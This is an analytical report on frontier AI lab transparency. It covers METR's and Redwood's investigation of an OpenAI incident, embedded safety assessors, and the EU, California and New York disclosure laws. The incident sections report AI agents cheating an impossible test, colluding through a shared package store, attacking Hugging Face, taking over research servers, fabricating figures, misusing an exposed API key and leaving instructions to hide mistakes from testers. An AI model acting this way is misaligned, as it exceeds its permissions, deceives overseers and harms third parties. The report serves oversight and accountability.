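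For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A much larger incident followed at OpenAI in July.

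### The Hugging Face incident

To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of problems called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards turned off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some of the problems were impossible by mistake, and the agents working on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

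*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that the agents downloaded private source code, among other things.

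About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unreleased model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a programme that tested only models due for release would have missed it.

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July. It brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its understanding of the attack, and invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour.

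### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood began work at OpenAI's offices on 29 July. OpenAI first offered them two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study the agents' logs only on the premises, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agreement listed seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether the agents collaborated, whether they hid their actions and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

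OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. By the third visit they had about 1,300, with raw chains of thought, as well as 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said the team did not learn until the last day how the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after two days, the investigators would have missed much of what happened.

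They also checked whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 sounds small, but if 5 percent of the messages had come from missing agents, the chance of a random sample containing none of them would have been only

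0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

But the messages also came from OpenAI, so this test couldn't detect conversations held elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of what the agents sent through the package store. The estimate seemed plausible to the investigators, but they didn't examine it carefully.

Reading the transcripts was harder than getting them. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' own view of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it or test how it would behave in other situations.

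### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material was from the final week. The inquiry excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

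Critics objected most to the exclusion of the later takeover. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the takeover was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Obsolete complains that OpenAI hasn't explained what it meant when it reported agents took control of a cluster of research servers.

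The inquiry also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents, in which outsiders would run the models involved and analyse the training data, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI also redacted some of what the investigators wrote about how it trained and used the prototype. It let them publish only 30 excerpts from the raw chains of thought, though their private report had more than 100.

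In this case, the training method was also relevant to safety. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI said it had trained the prototype to be more persistent than many other models and to collaborate more with other agents. Both traits could help explain the attack, but readers don't know how OpenAI produced them.

OpenAI published its own 38-page report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91 pages. OpenAI's report covers the whole two months, but in less depth. In it, OpenAI says that by 26 May an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and it wasn't their job to confirm it. The public account of what happened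 in May, June and late July therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

### OpenAI's misalignment reports

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing reports on misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer or user intended. OpenAI said it had been disclosing such cases less often than it wanted and that the framework would speed up disclosure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

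OpenAI began by describing six incidents. In one, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used an exposed API key without permission. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a real source. Another agent correctly listed some large lakes but couldn't provide the web citation it needed, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions on how to hide mistakes from testers.

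These cases embarrass OpenAI, which is some reason to believe its account of them. But OpenAI decides which incidents to report, and six examples don't show how common the behaviour is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state hasn't proved this and may define an incident differently from OpenAI. Readers could compare the state's count with OpenAI's only if OpenAI published a total and its rules for counting.

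### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Reuters later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, for fear that trade secrets would leak, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

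Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four narrower agreements, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

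- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two are still negotiating a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a further eight weeks planned for early 2027.
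- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

The table compares the main terms. OpenAI's right to ask for delays comes from its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
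| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate set of agreed questions for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
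| Delay | No right to delay reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | None | OpenAI can't remove Apollo's findings just for being unfavourable; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of models | The same for METR; the terms quoted for the other three don't mention payment |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it makes OpenAI look bad.

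One of Anthropic's terms is less clear than the table suggests. CNA reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News says Anthropic can redact these from METR's reports. If METR can't see the architecture at all, it can't check whether a model uses recurrent depth.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects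 to deepen its relationships with them, and that the industry has no standards for this work yet.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The written terms support his account, though he may hold a grudge because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the firings involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi thinks the firings may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, and notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

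Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside assessors, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological and chemical risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

### The first reports

METR had published nothing from its six embedded staff by 5 November, and Apollo will not finish its work at OpenAI until 2027. The nearest equivalent so far is METR's report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

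METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and saw data on training and computing power, as well as test results for unreleased models. It concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

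But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, Infobae reports. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details of a training recipe, but it leaves readers unable to judge whether another team would have drawn the same conclusion from data that METR itself had doubts about how to interpret.

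METR has shown one way an assessor can be more open about its dealings with a company. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

### Can assessors replace public disclosure?

Assessors are most useful where publishing would do real harm. OpenAI could show METR and Redwood its monitoring code without showing attackers how to evade the monitor. Sharing with assessors still carries some risk of leaks. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

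The main objection is that companies choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but a bank inspector works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't choose a different one. METR doesn't need the companies' money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it can't do this work unless they invite it and cooperate.

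This dependence affected the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it, though they stood by their conclusions. Admitting this makes the report more credible, but an investigator the company couldn't exclude would not have faced the same pressure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

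Giving outside assessors access is a poor reason for a company to withhold facts it could safely publish. OpenAI could report how many serious incidents it has recorded, and Anthropic could announce when its staff start using a stronger internal model, without either company explaining how it trained its models. Assessors could then spend their limited time on evidence that companies have better reasons to keep private, and check that the published facts are true.

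## What does the law make laboratories disclose?

European law gives a regulator access to most of a developer's method, while the public gets only an outline of the training data. California and New York make companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not how they train their models. The US Congress has passed no disclosure law for frontier models, though several proposals are pending.

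### The AI Act's three audiences

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. The disclosure duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out different duties for disclosure to regulators, business customers and the public.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's developer writes and keeps the technical documentation, and has to hand it over only when the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or a national authority asks. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and main design choices, origin and selection of the data, and training compute. An official with this file would know most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report.

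Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, then requires officials to protect any trade secrets and source code that laboratories disclose. The exceptions come from EU trade-secret law and include disclosures that expose wrongdoing.

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to the information listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and provenance of its training data. OpenAI has not published the size of a flagship model since GPT-3. However, Article 53 makes the duty to disclose this information subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a developer can argue that the parameter count is a trade secret.

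Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template. This applies to open-source models too, although the Act exempts their developers from the other two duties unless the model poses "systemic risks". The Act presumes such risks when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

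A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published on 10 July 2025, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without changing these duties. It gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include most chatbots sold by frontier developers. Inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. Frontier developers do most of their training in the United States, so the power to demand documents will probably matter more than the power to enter EU offices.

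### Reading the summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI finished its training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026, the day before the launch. The summary is seven pages long, and much of it gives less information than the template requires.

For the size of the text data, for example, the template has three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. OpenAI ticked the box above it, which has no upper limit. DeepSeek's V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, would go in the same box, so the answer barely helps anyone who wants to estimate Astra's training compute. The European Commission is responsible for this imprecision, not OpenAI. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the Commission chose broad ranges to protect trade secrets and did not ask for the exact mix of sources.

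The template is stricter about public datasets. A developer must name every dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data it used for text, images, audio or video. OpenAI ticked all four types but named only Common Crawl, and only as a source of text. If no public image dataset exceeded 3 percent, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3 percent each make only 99 percent. The same goes for audio and for video. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI used that many small datasets or left out large ones.

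OpenAI's answer about websites falls furthest short. The template asks for a list of internet domains covering the top 10 percent by the amount of content taken. OpenAI gave categories instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "document-hosting and sharing services". A newspaper or a photographer can't tell from these categories whether OpenAI used their site.

OpenAI could point to some unclear drafting. The Commission also described the list as a "summarised narrative", and *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported early doubts about whether the 10 percent applied to each type of content or to all of it together. But a developer could publish names under either reading, and the template suggests a downloadable file for long lists.

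Other answers on the form leave questions open. OpenAI gave March 2013 as the start of the web crawling period, more than two years before the company existed. Someone else must have collected the earliest material, though the template has a separate section for datasets compiled by others. When asked whether it had licensed data commercially, OpenAI added a box marked "other" and ticked that instead of "yes" or "no". It also disclosed that it had used other companies' models to generate training data, but did not name them.

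The summary has some practical uses. Website owners learn that the crawler is called GPTBot and is designed to obey instructions to stay away. Authors learn that OpenAI used a US government list of piracy sites to decide what to exclude, but not which sites it excluded.

### Late summaries and the first enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone for a missing summary, and the leading companies published none. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained in December 2025 that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only brief descriptions of their data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

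Two of these researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has kept searching for summaries. It had found 39 by early August, when enforcement began, and 80 by early December. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that companies also responded to the prospect of fines, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

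AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* uses 242 checks to grade each summary on transparency and usefulness. Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4's got D+ for both. Only Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ for both. The researchers want summaries that help people enforce their rights, and a reader with other priorities might grade them differently. Still, anyone can compare the summaries with the template and confirm the main complaint in the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

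The lab also lists 46 models whose summaries it couldn't find. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss, and several of IBM's recent Granite models, even though IBM led the voluntary transparency index. The list is preliminary, and one model's summary sometimes covers related models. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

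The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these companies had not published a detailed summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Other requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In October, the cash.ch headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests over attacks carried out by their models.

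The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that such requests come before any formal investigation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It can also check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a particular book or picture was in the training data. Rights holders would have to prove that in court.

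### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, responds to incidents and protects its unreleased weights. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to disclose the model's architecture or its training data, compute or procedure.

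A system card can serve as the report, so SB 53 mainly makes an existing practice mandatory. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This gives companies a reason to word their system cards carefully. OpenAI revised Astra's card six days after the launch, adding that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable.

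The threshold may exempt many leading models. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below it. If California counts compute in the same way, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for those models, though it published system cards anyway. Astra, trained on more than 100,000 chips, was probably above the threshold. Outsiders can't check either case, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model.

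Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore check a redaction later, but no official has to approve it in advance.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025),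 officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control of a model only if the result is death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's Hugging Face incident qualifies, because it began in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

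SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The attorney general's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is still pending. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only in the extreme cases above, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of the 80 incidents in the lawsuit, even if the state describes them accurately.

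A separate California law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring laboratories to disclose their methods. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. Like the European template, it does not require them to explain what they did with the data.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

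Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. California allows 15 days. Developers can redact trade secrets from the framework. Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower rules, and it doesn't require developers to publish their training methods.

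### Federal proposals and the Federal Trade Commission

Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like today's embedded assessors, these evaluators could learn a great deal about training without the company publishing anything, but the company couldn't choose them or turn them away.

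The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is using its existing powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry is still open, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. The agency generally keeps documents from such inquiries confidential, so the public will probably see them only if a lawsuit follows.

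### Should developers have to disclose their methods?

The best argument for requiring disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has failed even where it would be a small burden. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to produce a data summary if much smaller developers can. A rule that applied to all developers would also stop copyright lawsuits from falling mainly on those that are honest about their sources.

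According to the Commission, data summaries are compulsory because copyright holders and people whose personal data a company has collected can't enforce their rights without knowing what the company took. It also says that business customers need to know which languages and groups the data represent, and that researchers need to study a model's limitations. These reasons support disclosing the sources of data much more than they support disclosing the learning rate or the design of a reward, which would also help scientists but which they have no legal right to see.

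Trade-secret law is the main obstacle to requiring more disclosure. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep private, and it permanently loses that status once published. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes secrets it had promised to protect. But the court did not extend this protection to a company that submitted data in return for permission to sell its product, knowing the government might publish them.

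A clear rule announced in advance would therefore be easier to defend than a sudden demand for old secrets. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer doesn't need a licence to sell an AI model in the United States and so gets nothing in return for disclosure. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

Companies can also claim too much information as trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that trade-secret claims make the AI Act harder to enforce. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) treats secrecy as a conditional limit on transparency and draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*. In that case, which concerned an automated credit check, the EU's highest court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the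 two sides' interests. If the AI Office applied the same rule to Astra's list of websites, OpenAI would have to justify keeping the names of publicly accessible sites secret.

Security is a better reason to keep methods from the public, but it is also a reason to be cautious about giving them to regulators. An agency that held the methods of every frontier laboratory would be an attractive target for spies, and one break-in could expose every company's secrets. The AI Act reduces this danger by leaving the documentation with the developer until an official asks for it. The drawback is that nobody outside the company might read it until something has gone wrong.

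Astra's launch shows how much more the law makes laboratories disclose about risk than about method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step, given the right tools and access. The table shows what three kinds of reader could learn about Astra. The regulator's column lists what officials are entitled to receive, which may be more than they have asked for.

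| Subject | The public | A regulator | A rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Neither | Both, if the AI Office asks | Neither, unless it builds products on Astra and OpenAI doesn't claim a trade secret |
| Training compute | More than 100,000 GPUs, which OpenAI chose to reveal | The number of operations and the training time, if the AI Office asks | The same as the public, with more experience to base an estimate on |
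| Training data | Broad size ranges, Common Crawl and types of website | Origin, selection and filtering, if the AI Office asks | The same as the public, which is too little to copy |
| Training recipe | A few general remarks | Techniques and main design choices, if the AI Office asks; nothing in California | The same as the public, plus whatever it learns from leaks and new staff |
| Dangerous abilities | Test results and safeguards in the system card | A fuller safety report for the AI Office | The same as the public, which shows it what is possible |
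| Incidents | Cases that OpenAI publishes, and anonymised totals from California from 2027 | Individual reports of incidents that meet the legal definitions | The same as the public |
| Risks from internal use | Mainly OpenAI's general framework | Regular summaries for California | The same as the public |
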